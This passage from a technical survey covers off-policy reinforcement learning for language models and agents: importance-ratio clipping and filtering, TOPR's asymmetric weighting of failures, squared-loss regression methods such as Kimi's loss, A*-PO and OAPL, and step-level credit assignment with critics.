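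A ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first probability changes by only about 0.001, but its ratio is 100. The second changes by 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is within PPO's usual clipping range, so PPO would clip the harmless change and allow the larger one. The paper's method instead penalises the absolute change in probability. Beyond a set limit, the penalty reverses the update and moves the token's probability back, whereas clipping only stops the update from moving it further.

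### Token ratios and whole trajectories

Most systems use a separate ratio for each token because those ratios stay close to 1. Hu and colleagues explain what this leaves uncorrected. A token's ratio adjusts for how likely the current policy is to write that token after the recorded history, but not for how likely it is to reach that history. They show that the resulting error in expected reward is at most

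$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at position $t$. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is 0.0001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the error is at most 0.02 times $A_{\max}$. If it is 0.001 at each token, the limit is 100 times higher, which is too large to guarantee anything for a reward between 0 and 1.

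In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced a training collapse to this missing correction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 1,024 updates at a time on responses from a frozen copy. With ordinary clipping, accuracy levelled off at a low level. Widening the permitted range of the probability ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 sped up early learning, but training later collapsed. In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio for tokens in below-average responses dropped sharply.

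They then looked for the first token in each of these responses whose ratio was below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001. Ignoring only the tokens below the threshold did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the other tokens after the first such token did. Those later tokens had ordinary ratios, although they followed text that the model would now almost never write. If an agent's failed run opened with a query that the model has since abandoned, training with token-level ratios would still give nearly full weight to the hundreds of tokens after that query.

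To fix this, Tian and colleagues drop a below-average response entirely once any of its tokens crosses the threshold. With the wider clipping range, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.8% to 48.0%. Standard GRPO, which used each batch for only four updates, reached 47.3%. The new method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and scored 2.1 points lower on the fifth (48.2% against 50.3%). It also cut total training time by about a third. They report each method's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated.

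Hu and colleagues compared token and trajectory filters more directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the same drift measure and threshold, applied either to individual tokens or to the average over a trajectory. With the trajectory filter, training remained stable for 2,160 updates and the model ended at 53.1% on the AMC23 competition. With the token filter, the model reached 51.9%, then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237, while its training reward dropped from 0.18 to 0.01.

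Hu and colleagues also trained agents without the token ratios or the trajectory filter on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. After 40 updates, the success rate was 35.0% instead of 81.0% in familiar settings and 27.6% instead of 77.6% in new ones. This shows that old agent data needed some correction, but not how much each part contributed, because both were removed together.

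Developers of large models combine these ideas in different ways:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes dropping a whole response only if its advantage is negative and its tokens have, on average, become much less likely. The developers trained on reasoning and agent tasks together and report that this improved stability in some settings.
- The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding any token whose ratio falls outside a two-sided range. It also excludes the stale opening of a long trajectory, provided enough of the rest is fresh. This saves expensive runs, but the remaining tokens still follow a history that the current policy may no longer produce.
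- GSPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, because the reward also applies to the whole response. According to *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this made large models more stable to train, though it clipped a larger fraction of tokens.
- *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) keeps token-level filtering but allows larger changes where the model was uncertain about the next token. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, this raised accuracy from 32.5% to 37.3% compared with a fixed threshold.

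Moderately old data may not need a specialized ratio-based method. In *Part II*, their report on the ROLL Flash training system, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods on mathematics, with the lag capped at two updates in one setting and eight in another. All performed about as well as synchronous training, and plain GRPO was among the strong ones.

The learning rate helps explain why studies disagree about how much lag is safe. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronisations. A lag of eight may therefore be riskier than a lag of hundreds at a much smaller learning rate.

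### Tapering only the failures

Le Roux and colleagues start from the observation that successes and failures need different treatment. A success that has become unlikely should keep its full weight so that the model can relearn it, while a failure that has become unlikely needs no further attention. Their method, TOPR, uses the gradient

$$\sum_{R(\tau)\ge0}\mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\;+\sum_{R(\tau)<0}\mu(\tau)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},1\Big)R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau).$$

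The first sum is reward-weighted regression on the successes, and the second is truncated importance sampling on the failures. The table shows how much of a trajectory's original weight each method applies, with ε = 0.2 for PPO.

| Trajectory | No ratio | Exact ratio | Truncated at 1 | PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, now half as likely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Success, now twice as likely | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
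| Failure, now half as likely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failure, now twice as likely | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The TOPR objective has an upper bound. Write $x=\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$. A failure contributes $\mu(\tau)R(\tau)$ times

$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\le1,\\ 1+\log x & \text{if } x>1.\end{cases}$$

This function is never negative and a failure's $R(\tau)$ is always negative, so a failure contributes at most zero, when its probability is zero. Each success contributes $\mu(\tau)R(\tau)(1+\log x)$, and the reward-weighted regression target maximises the sum of these terms. In the four-trajectory example, with rewards of 1 and −1, the objective therefore cannot exceed 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or about 0.52. This bound requires that the ratio can fall all the way to zero. If failures always kept even 1% of their weight, their term would again contain a logarithm that grows without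 limit as their probability approaches zero.

In this example, a policy that splits evenly between A and B maximises both parts at once. An unrestricted policy would reach the same target from the successes alone, but including the failures speeds up learning. At the start, they double the expected gradient. Once failures are rare, the gradient is about six times what it would be with successes alone. A real network may also end up with a different policy, because it cannot represent every distribution and stops after a limited number of updates.

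*UP* (2026) introduces a similar asymmetry into PPO. It removes the limit on updates from successes but keeps one on updates from failures, which would otherwise destabilise training.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass, with rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty.

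On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE suffered the collapse described in the previous section. Most of its solutions eventually lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer, so the scorer counted them as invalid. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. Direct preference optimisation did better but remained well below TOPR, the only one of the four to reduce invalid solutions substantially. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

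Training on the successes alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did. Including the failures helped most on problems the model rarely or never solved. In a separate test, Le Roux and colleagues trained a model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

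The case for TOPR over other ratio methods is weaker and rests on its robustness. Truncating the ratio for successes as well as failures gave slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but did worse when successes had little weight. Even the exact ratio matched TOPR under the default settings, which limit the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and made 60% of the data failures, TOPR still improved on the original model, while training with the exact ratio raised the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

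All of these solutions were at most 512 tokens long, and the model itself generated them at the start of the round. Agent trajectories can be far longer. If the tokens of a 10,000-token failure become 0.1% less likely on average, the ratio for the whole trajectory falls to about 0.00005. TOPR would then give the failure almost no weight, making it much like filtering. Logs from another model are even harder to use, because TOPR requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, and Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with such data. *ASymPO* balances good and bad responses without these probabilities, by normalising each response's log-probability under the current policy.

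The clearest evidence that agents benefit from training on failures comes from Hu and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, using token ratios and their trajectory filter. With failures included, the model averaged 36.2% over three benchmarks after 700 updates and made 3.3 tool calls per attempt. Without updates from failures, it scored 9.8% and stopped calling the tool. The original TOPR experiments found no such collapse from training on successes alone, so the tool or the many rounds of training on new data may explain the difference.

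### How much weight should failures have?

With rewards of 1 and −1, the baseline $b$ sets the balance between successes and failures. Each success has a weight of $1-b$ and each failure a weight of $-(1+b)$ before any ratio. If a fraction $p$ of the data are successes, their effective share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)(1+b)}.$$

Solving for the baseline gives

$$b=\frac{p-\tilde p}{p+\tilde p-2p\tilde p}.$$

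Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% successes and one with 50%. They then varied the effective share of successes from 1% to 100% by changing the baseline. The accuracy peak at about 10–20% mentioned in the previous section appeared with both datasets, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50%. The optimum was similar on MATH.

The baseline that achieves this depends heavily on the data. An effective share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.70 when half the solutions are correct and −0.23 when a tenth are. Both baselines are well above the mean rewards, which are 0 and −0.8. The main GSM8K comparison used no baseline, so TOPR's effective share there equaled the share of correct solutions. That was about 67%, far from the best effective share.

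One explanation is that failures come mostly from hard problems, while filtering favours easy ones. Changing the data worked slightly better than changing the baseline. In an experiment over several rounds, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

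The 10–20% figure comes from one family of models on two sets of mathematics problems. It also depends on the taper, because at these shares failures initially have four to nine times the total weight of successes, which would be dangerous if the negative weights were fixed.

### Remoteness-aware control

In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) study training that reuses the same failures many times. They define an action's remoteness as $D=-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is large when the current policy is unlikely to take that action. Each negative update makes the action more remote but does not weaken the next update.

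They find the same tipping point as in the previous section and extend the result to policies with continuous actions. Training can converge only if successes have more total weight than failures, and the final policy then lies somewhat beyond the one that training on successes alone would produce.

The proposed remedy leaves successes alone and multiplies each failure's weight by

$$\omega(D)=\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\tfrac{D-\tau}{c}\big)\Big),$$

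where τ is now a threshold, and λ and $c$ control how quickly the weight fades beyond it. In terms of probability, this is

$$\omega=\min\big(1,\;(e^{\tau}\pi)^{\lambda/c}\big).$$

Setting $\lambda/c=1$ and $e^{-\tau}=\mu$ gives $\min(1,\pi/\mu)$, which is TOPR's weight. Both methods therefore smoothly reduce the weight on failures as they become unlikely, but not the weight on successes. Under repeated training, this taper slows the decline in a failure's probability from exponential to roughly proportional to $t^{-c/\lambda}$ after $t$ updates. For TOPR, this is $1/t$, the same rate as with fresh sampling.

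The two methods differ in what triggers the fading. TOPR compares a failure's current probability with its probability under the behaviour policy, while Huo and colleagues can use a fixed threshold that does not depend on that policy. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.2 and $\lambda/c=1$. When C falls from 0.6 to 0.3, TOPR halves its weight, but the fixed threshold leaves it at full weight because the policy still fails this way often. A failure that had a probability of 0.01 from the start gets full weight under TOPR but only 5% under the fixed threshold. A fixed threshold also works on logs with no recorded probabilities.

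In simulations with continuous actions, removing the remote failures prevented collapse, while removing the nearby ones mostly did not. The evidence from language models is more limited. Huo and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, using one fixed set of solutions throughout. Their method solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.4% for both a lowered baseline and a version of TOPR. When the model gave its most likely answer, their method scored 7.6% and the TOPR version 7.5%. That version estimated its reference policy instead of using the recorded probabilities, so the experiment did not test the original TOPR.

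The experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest a limit to any taper that works on individual tokens. The tokens that caused their collapse followed remote tokens but were not remote themselves. In Countdown, Huo and colleagues averaged remoteness over the whole response, which partly covers such tokens. But in a long agent run, a single abandoned tool call would hardly change the average, even though it makes everything after it unlikely.

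## Regression onto the KL-regularised optimum

The methods in the previous section multiply a failure's weight by a probability ratio. Another group subtracts the logarithm of the ratio from the weight, which limits how far training can move the probabilities of both successes and failures. These methods treat training as regression, fitting the policy's log-probabilities to target values.

### A squared loss on the log ratio

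As earlier sections showed, the policy π* that best trades reward against KL divergence from μ satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}=R(\tau)-V^*,\qquad V^*=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the soft value. To train a policy towards this equation, one can replace $V^*$ with an estimate $\hat V$ and minimise the squared error:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}-\big(R(\tau)-\hat V\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

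If the estimate is right, π* has zero error on every trajectory, so it minimises the loss whichever policy generated the data. There is therefore no need to weight trajectories by probability ratios, though computing the loss still requires each trajectory's probability under μ (or another reference policy).

Up to a constant factor, gradient descent on this loss follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(R(\tau)-\hat V-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\Big].$$

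At π = μ the logarithm is zero, and each trajectory has the weight $R-\hat V$, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. A success's weight falls as it becomes more likely, and turns negative once its probability passes the target. A failure's negative weight shrinks to zero as it becomes less likely, so training can't lower its probability indefinitely.

Long trajectories are also easier to handle. The ratio of about 21,000 from the earlier 1,000-token example has a logarithm of about 10, so at β = 0.1 it subtracts about 1 from the weight.

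### The baseline becomes an estimate

The baseline in this squared loss has a correct value. The loss has fixed numerical targets, so errors in the baseline do not cancel, and they change the policy that training approaches. Exact mirror descent, which repeatedly computes π* and uses it as the next μ, does not have this problem. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) observes that subtracting the mean reward from every reward leaves the mirror descent update unchanged, because normalising the probabilities cancels the subtraction.

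Take a group of four trajectories with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and let β = 0.1. The direct estimate of the soft value is the log-mean-exp, which replaces the expectation under μ with the group's average:

$$\hat V=\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(R_i/\beta)\Big)=0.1\,\log\frac{e^{10}+3}{4}\approx0.86.$$

Raising the temperature in this formula lowers the baseline, which approaches the group mean as the temperature goes to infinity. The last two columns show the probability each trajectory would have if it met its target exactly, divided by its probability under μ.

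| Baseline | Value | Advantage of success | Advantage of failure | Target ratio, success | Target ratio, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp, temperature 0.1 | 0.86 | +0.14 | −0.86 | 4.0 | 0.0002 |
| Log-mean-exp, temperature 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | −0.36 | 618 | 0.03 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1,808 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the four ratios average exactly 1, as they should for probabilities that sum to one. In the last row, they average about 450. If the group is representative of μ, no policy can reach those targets, and training can only approximate them.

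Log-mean-exp follows the formula for the soft value, but its estimates are too low on average in small groups. In the four-trajectory example, where μ succeeds 20% of the time, the soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.84, but the average estimate is 0.52 from groups of four and 0.70 from groups of eight. Much of the shortfall comes from groups without a success, which make up about 41% of groups of four. In these groups the baseline and all advantages are 0, so the loss only pulls the policy back towards μ.

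The group mean estimates the mean reward instead, but it is less noisy when successes are rare. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the errors that these two baselines cause in the regression targets in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. For a success rate $p$, log-mean-exp has the larger error when the group contains fewer than roughly $1/p$ attempts, or 20 attempts on a task that the model solves 5% of the time.

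A third option is to sample the reference policy before training and store an estimate for each task. This allows more samples per task, because generating them involves no gradient calculations, but the estimate is valid only while the reference policy stays fixed. A fourth option is to train a value network to predict the soft value. This works with a single trajectory per task but requires training a second model. Xu and colleagues also mention a method that needs no estimate, because it fits the difference between two trajectories for the same task and the soft value cancels.

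### Kimi's loss and A*-PO

Moonshot used the group mean when it trained its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. Expanding the square shows what this does. Apart from constants and a scale factor, the loss for a group of $K$ is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\log\pi(\tau_i)+\frac{\beta}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i)}{\mu(\tau_i)}\Big)^2.$$

Yao and colleagues interpret this as group-mean REINFORCE plus a penalty on squared changes in log-probability. The penalty has zero gradient at π = μ, so it affects the updates only from the second step onward. Their pairwise derivation takes a single step, so it gives group-mean REINFORCE without the penalty.

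Xu and colleagues tested Kimi's loss on mathematics problems, making 16 updates on each large batch of responses. They scored models by their average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 19.6% with Kimi's loss, 13.8% with GRPO, and 18.5% with fresh data for every update. Training with Kimi's loss took less than a quarter as long per token as training on fresh data. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 44.0% with Kimi's loss and 32.2% with GRPO. GSPO, the variant with one ratio per response, matched Kimi's loss on the larger model but reached only 13.8% on the smaller one. Replacing the group mean with log-mean-exp made training very unstable, and sometimes made it collapse, even at a much higher β.

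A*-PO estimates each problem's log-mean-exp before training and stores it. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed this estimate from eight responses per problem, sampled from the original model. They then trained with the squared loss on fresh responses, one per problem, and kept the original model as the reference throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after 11 hours of training. GRPO scored 73.2% after 20 hours, but it estimated its baseline from only two responses per problem. On smaller models, the two methods were about equally accurate, and A*-PO's advantage was mainly speed.

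Brantley and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the soft value and 0.001 for the regression, although both uses of β come from the same equation, which gives no reason for the values to differ. They explain that in practice a high β smooths the value estimate, while a low β lets the policy move further from the reference in pursuit of reward. In a separate test, they dropped problems on which all eight initial samples failed, which cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy.

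### OAPL against GRPO

OAPL (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*) adapts A*-PO to old data. Its reference policy is the lagging copy of the model that generates the responses. The trainer minimises the squared loss on those responses, with a log-mean-exp baseline computed from each group. After a fixed number of updates, the trainer copies its parameters to the lagging model and discards the old data, so every group comes from a single μ.

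Moving the reference in this way also removes a limit on A*-PO, whose target stays tied to the original model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the reward after $t$ exact rounds of mirror descent falls short of the best by at most $\beta\log(1/p)/t$, where $p$ is the starting policy's probability of a best response. OAPL approximates these rounds, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

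Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already reasoned at length. With OAPL, the copy of the model that generated training data was synchronised every 50 updates. GRPO's data were at most one update old, and it used importance weights to correct for differences between the training and generation software. OAPL was more accurate on all three competitions tested (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO, all from 2025), whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Its outputs also stayed varied, while the variety of GRPO's collapsed. OAPL remained stable even with 100 updates between synchronisations. The reported accuracies are each run's best during training, averaged over three runs. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of OAPL's temperatures and describe no similar search for GRPO, which may have favoured OAPL.

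A second experiment, on programming, went much further off-policy. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and Ritter and colleagues discarded the problems it never solved. They trained the model on the rest for about 400 updates without refreshing the data, generated new solutions to 4,000 problems, and trained for four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

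When Ritter and colleagues tested DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, it scored below its published 60.6%, and they could not find out why. They also used the test problems to choose the best of four OAPL checkpoints. Neither issue is likely to explain such a large saving in samples, but both weaken the claim of slightly higher accuracy.

OAPL used a temperature of 1 for the baseline and 0.001 for the regression. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, a failure has an advantage of −0.36, and its weight reaches zero only when its log ratio is about −357. For a response of 10,000 tokens, that means each token becomes about 3.5% less likely on average. The penalty can therefore limit the total change in a long response's probability even though it is weak for any single token.

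*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, applied OAPL to an agent. Databricks trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. When the history grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The final reward trains these summaries along with the searches and answers. Training on two kinds of search task improved the agent's performance on both, and on four other kinds it had not trained on. The training did not use the clipped weights or deleted data that GRPO often needs on large models. Databricks also put a large effort into synthesising training questions, so the gains do not isolate the effect of the loss. The environment also suits the loss unusually well, because the closed form for whole trajectories does not hold when the environment's responses are random, and a given search of a fixed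 collection returns the same passages each time.

### Matching the current policy's advantage

Another way to avoid estimating $V^*$ directly is to let the baseline change with the policy. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, fit $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the soft advantage of the current policy. For trajectory $i$ in a group of $K$, they estimate this as

$$R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(R_j-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_j)}\Big).$$

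The baseline is the mean regularised return of the other trajectories. As Do and colleagues prove, a policy's log ratios equal its own soft advantages everywhere only if the policy is optimal. For the optimal policy, the baseline equals $V^*$, so there is no need to calculate a log-mean-exp. On fresh data, each gradient step also follows the gradient of the KL-regularised objective exactly.

On old data this second property fails, so Do and colleagues restore the probability ratio of the complete trajectory as a weight on the squared error. The best of the four versions they tried replaced the adjusted baseline with the mean reward, so it differs from Kimi's loss only in using a fixed reference policy and weighting by the ratio. The ratio usually falls as responses get longer, so long responses get less weight, a problem the other methods here avoid. Do and colleagues regard this as a benefit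 because it encourages concise reasoning, but in a long agent task it could leave most of the data with almost no weight.

In their tests, a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.6% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with their method and 38.8% when trained with GRPO. The mathematics-specialised version reached 43.2%, compared with 41.2% for the best GRPO variant, and 45.3% when training also included written solutions from a fixed dataset. The gains in programming were about one point. A regularly updated copy of the model generated the responses, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs on data hundreds of updates old.

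### The policy the squared loss really favours

With the group mean as baseline, the targets in the table were impossible to meet. Working out where training ends up instead requires the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Write $\rho=\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$ and $A$ for the advantage. Minimising the squared loss under this constraint gives, for every trajectory,

$$\log\rho+c\,\rho=\frac{A}{\beta},$$

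where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for ρ involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$, so researchers call the result a Lambert target. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that the sign of $c$ depends on the total probability that the unconstrained targets would need,

$$T=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\exp(A/\beta)\big].$$

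- If $T=1$, then $c=0$ and the target is the usual exponential one. The exact soft value gives this result.
- If $T>1$, then $c$ is positive, and the term $c\rho$ holds back the trajectories whose probability has risen most.
- If $T<1$, then $c$ is negative, and the same term pushes those trajectories further up.

The mean reward is always below the soft value unless all rewards are equal, so it makes $T$ greater than 1. Xu and colleagues had already derived the resulting policy and found that it maximises

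$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)-\frac{c\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Kimi's loss therefore contains a second, unintended penalty, which is the $\chi^2$ measure of coverage from the discussion of pessimism. For rewards of 0 and 1, this penalty stays substantial even when β is very small, and it slows learning most when the success rate is low.

The three-action problem of Yao and colleagues shows the effect. The actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and μ chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Plain REINFORCE with the mean as baseline ends up always choosing the second action. At β = 0.1, the squared loss with the exact soft value has a target that chooses the best action 55% of the time. Using the mean reward as the baseline instead lowers this to 22%.

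### Why small groups make log-mean-exp unstable

Within each group, the log-mean-exp baseline gives ratios that average exactly 1. But the same trajectory can appear in many groups with different baselines, and the squared loss fits its average advantage across them. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so $T$ falls below 1 and $c$ becomes negative. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that the nominal version of OAPL has an unstable target whenever groups are finite and their rewards vary.

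In the four-trajectory example with groups of four, a success has an average advantage of 0.10 and a failure −0.43, which gives $T=0.56$, so the targets account for only 56% of the probability. If the policy can produce only these four trajectories, the remaining 44% goes almost entirely to the successes, making them 4.9 times as likely as under μ instead of the 2.7 times their advantage implies. With $c$ held fixed, a small error in a success's advantage also changes its ratio about 2.5 times as much as it would with $c=0$. In a language model, some of that 44% could instead go to responses that are not in the data, which the loss does not constrain.

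This also explains why separate temperatures help. Calculating the baseline at a temperature of 1 brings it close to the group mean, which tends to make $c$ positive again. Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that uses one β throughout and sets the baseline to the group mean minus β:

$$A_i=R_i-\bar R+\beta.$$

This guarantees that $c$ is at least 1. Let $f(u)$ be the ratio $\rho$ that solves $\log\rho+\rho=u$, which is the target equation with $c=1$. The function $f$ is convex, and $f(1)=1$. The new advantages average $\beta$, so $A/\beta$ averages 1, and by Jensen's inequality the ratios $f(A/\beta)$ average at least 1. If they average more than 1, the total probability is too high, and $c$ has to rise above 1 to bring it down.

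Like the shift in Asymmetric REINFORCE, the lower baseline adds imitation of the data but slows improvement. The table gives the target success rate at β = 0.1 in the four-trajectory example, where μ succeeds 20% of the time.

| Baseline | Success rate, very large groups | $c$ | Success rate, groups of four | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| Group mean | 0.91 | 1.43 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
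| Group mean minus β | 0.81 | 1.87 | 0.72 | 1.58 |

Log-mean-exp still has the highest target, but it is sensitive to error. The more cautious baselines can make up the difference over several rounds if the data are refreshed.

Sakhi and colleagues tested the new baseline on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using mathematics problems and groups of four. With data 32 updates old, their method stayed stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. OAPL became unstable at the smaller values, where its outputs quickly lost variety and its accuracy fell. At lags of 128 and 256 updates, their method kept learning and reached higher accuracy, while OAPL's outputs either lost variety or became increasingly random, depending on the lag. The increasing randomness is consistent with probability leaking to responses outside the data, but they did not check for this.

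The comparison used the same β for both parts of OAPL, whereas Ritter and colleagues used separate values, 1 and 0.001, and saw no collapse at lags of up to about 400. The comparison therefore supports the diagnosis of the nominal formula more than it counts against OAPL as its developers run it. Sakhi and colleagues also reported no test of the plain group mean. At β = 0.001, their baseline differs from the group mean by only 0.001, so most of the improvement at that setting probably comes from dropping log-mean-exp. The shift from the group mean matters more at β = 0.1, where OAPL was already stable.

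## Tasks with many steps: which actions earned the reward, and which were lucky

The objectives described so far give each trajectory a single weight. An agent's run may contain dozens of tool calls, and the same weight multiplies the log-probability of each one, whether it helped, did nothing or made the task harder. Long tasks also leave more room for luck, so a high reward may be due to a lucky response from the environment rather than a good decision.

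### One weight for every action

Suppose an agent completes a task 20% of the time, and a good opening query raises this to 30%. With a baseline of 0.2, every action in a successful run has a weight of +0.8 and every action in a failed run has −0.2. Runs that open with the good query still fail 70% of the time, so most of them push its probability down. Its average weight is nevertheless positive:

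$$0.3\times0.8-0.7\times0.2=0.1.$$

The weight on an opening query that makes no difference averages 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so copying the weight to every action gives the right result with enough fresh runs. But the good query's weight has a standard deviation of 0.46, so it takes about 21 runs containing that query to bring the typical error in the average down to 0.1, the size of the effect. Long histories rarely repeat, so few actions get that many runs.

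Training only on successes removes this cancellation and reinforces every useless step in a successful run. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged about 15,800 search rounds from successful runs and rated 14% of them as contributing nothing.

Gradient estimates can get noisier as tasks get longer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a single-run gradient estimate is at most proportional to the number of actions. On a simulated running robot, they found that the variance of GRPO's estimate, divided by the squared size of its average gradient, rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. Hu and colleagues point out that long failures can also dominate an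 update. If every token counts equally, a failed run of 300 turns has about ten times the influence of one with 30 turns.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play Snake. They gave every step an advantage based on the whole episode's reward. The final score averaged −1.49 over eight training runs, but the best run reached 0.45. They attribute this inconsistency mainly to too little exploration, and suggest that imprecise credit for individual steps may also have contributed.

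### Critics that value each step

Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but that changes the reward. The methods in this section keep the final reward and divide the credit for it among the steps. The oldest approach uses a critic. In 2024, ArCHer trained a critic to estimate the value of whole turns of a conversation, while a separate update trained the agent's choice of tokens within each turn. Also in 2024, DigiRL used value estimates to choose which recorded steps a phone-operating agent should imitate.

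A critic $V(h)$ predicts the final reward from the history so far. When the reward arrives only at the end, there are two simple ways to calculate a step's advantage:

$$V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R-V(h_t).$$

The left-hand version gives a step credit for how much it changed the critic's prediction. For the last step, the actual reward replaces $V(h_{t+1})$. The right-hand version compares the final reward with what the critic expected before the step. PPO usually mixes the two with a parameter λ, where 0 gives the left-hand version and 1 gives the right-hand one.

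The four-trajectory example shows the difference if each run has two steps, a tool call and then an answer. Under μ, the agent succeeds 20% of the time overall, but one time in seven after a well-formed call and one in three after a malformed one. The table gives each step's advantage, computed with an exact critic.

| Trajectory | Same weight for both steps | Call, λ = 1 | Call, λ = 0 | Answer, either λ |
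|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (succeeds, well-formed) | +0.80 | +0.80 | −0.06 | +0.86 |
| B (succeeds, malformed) | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.13 | +0.67 |
| C (fails, well-formed) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| D (fails, malformed) | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.13 | −0.33 |

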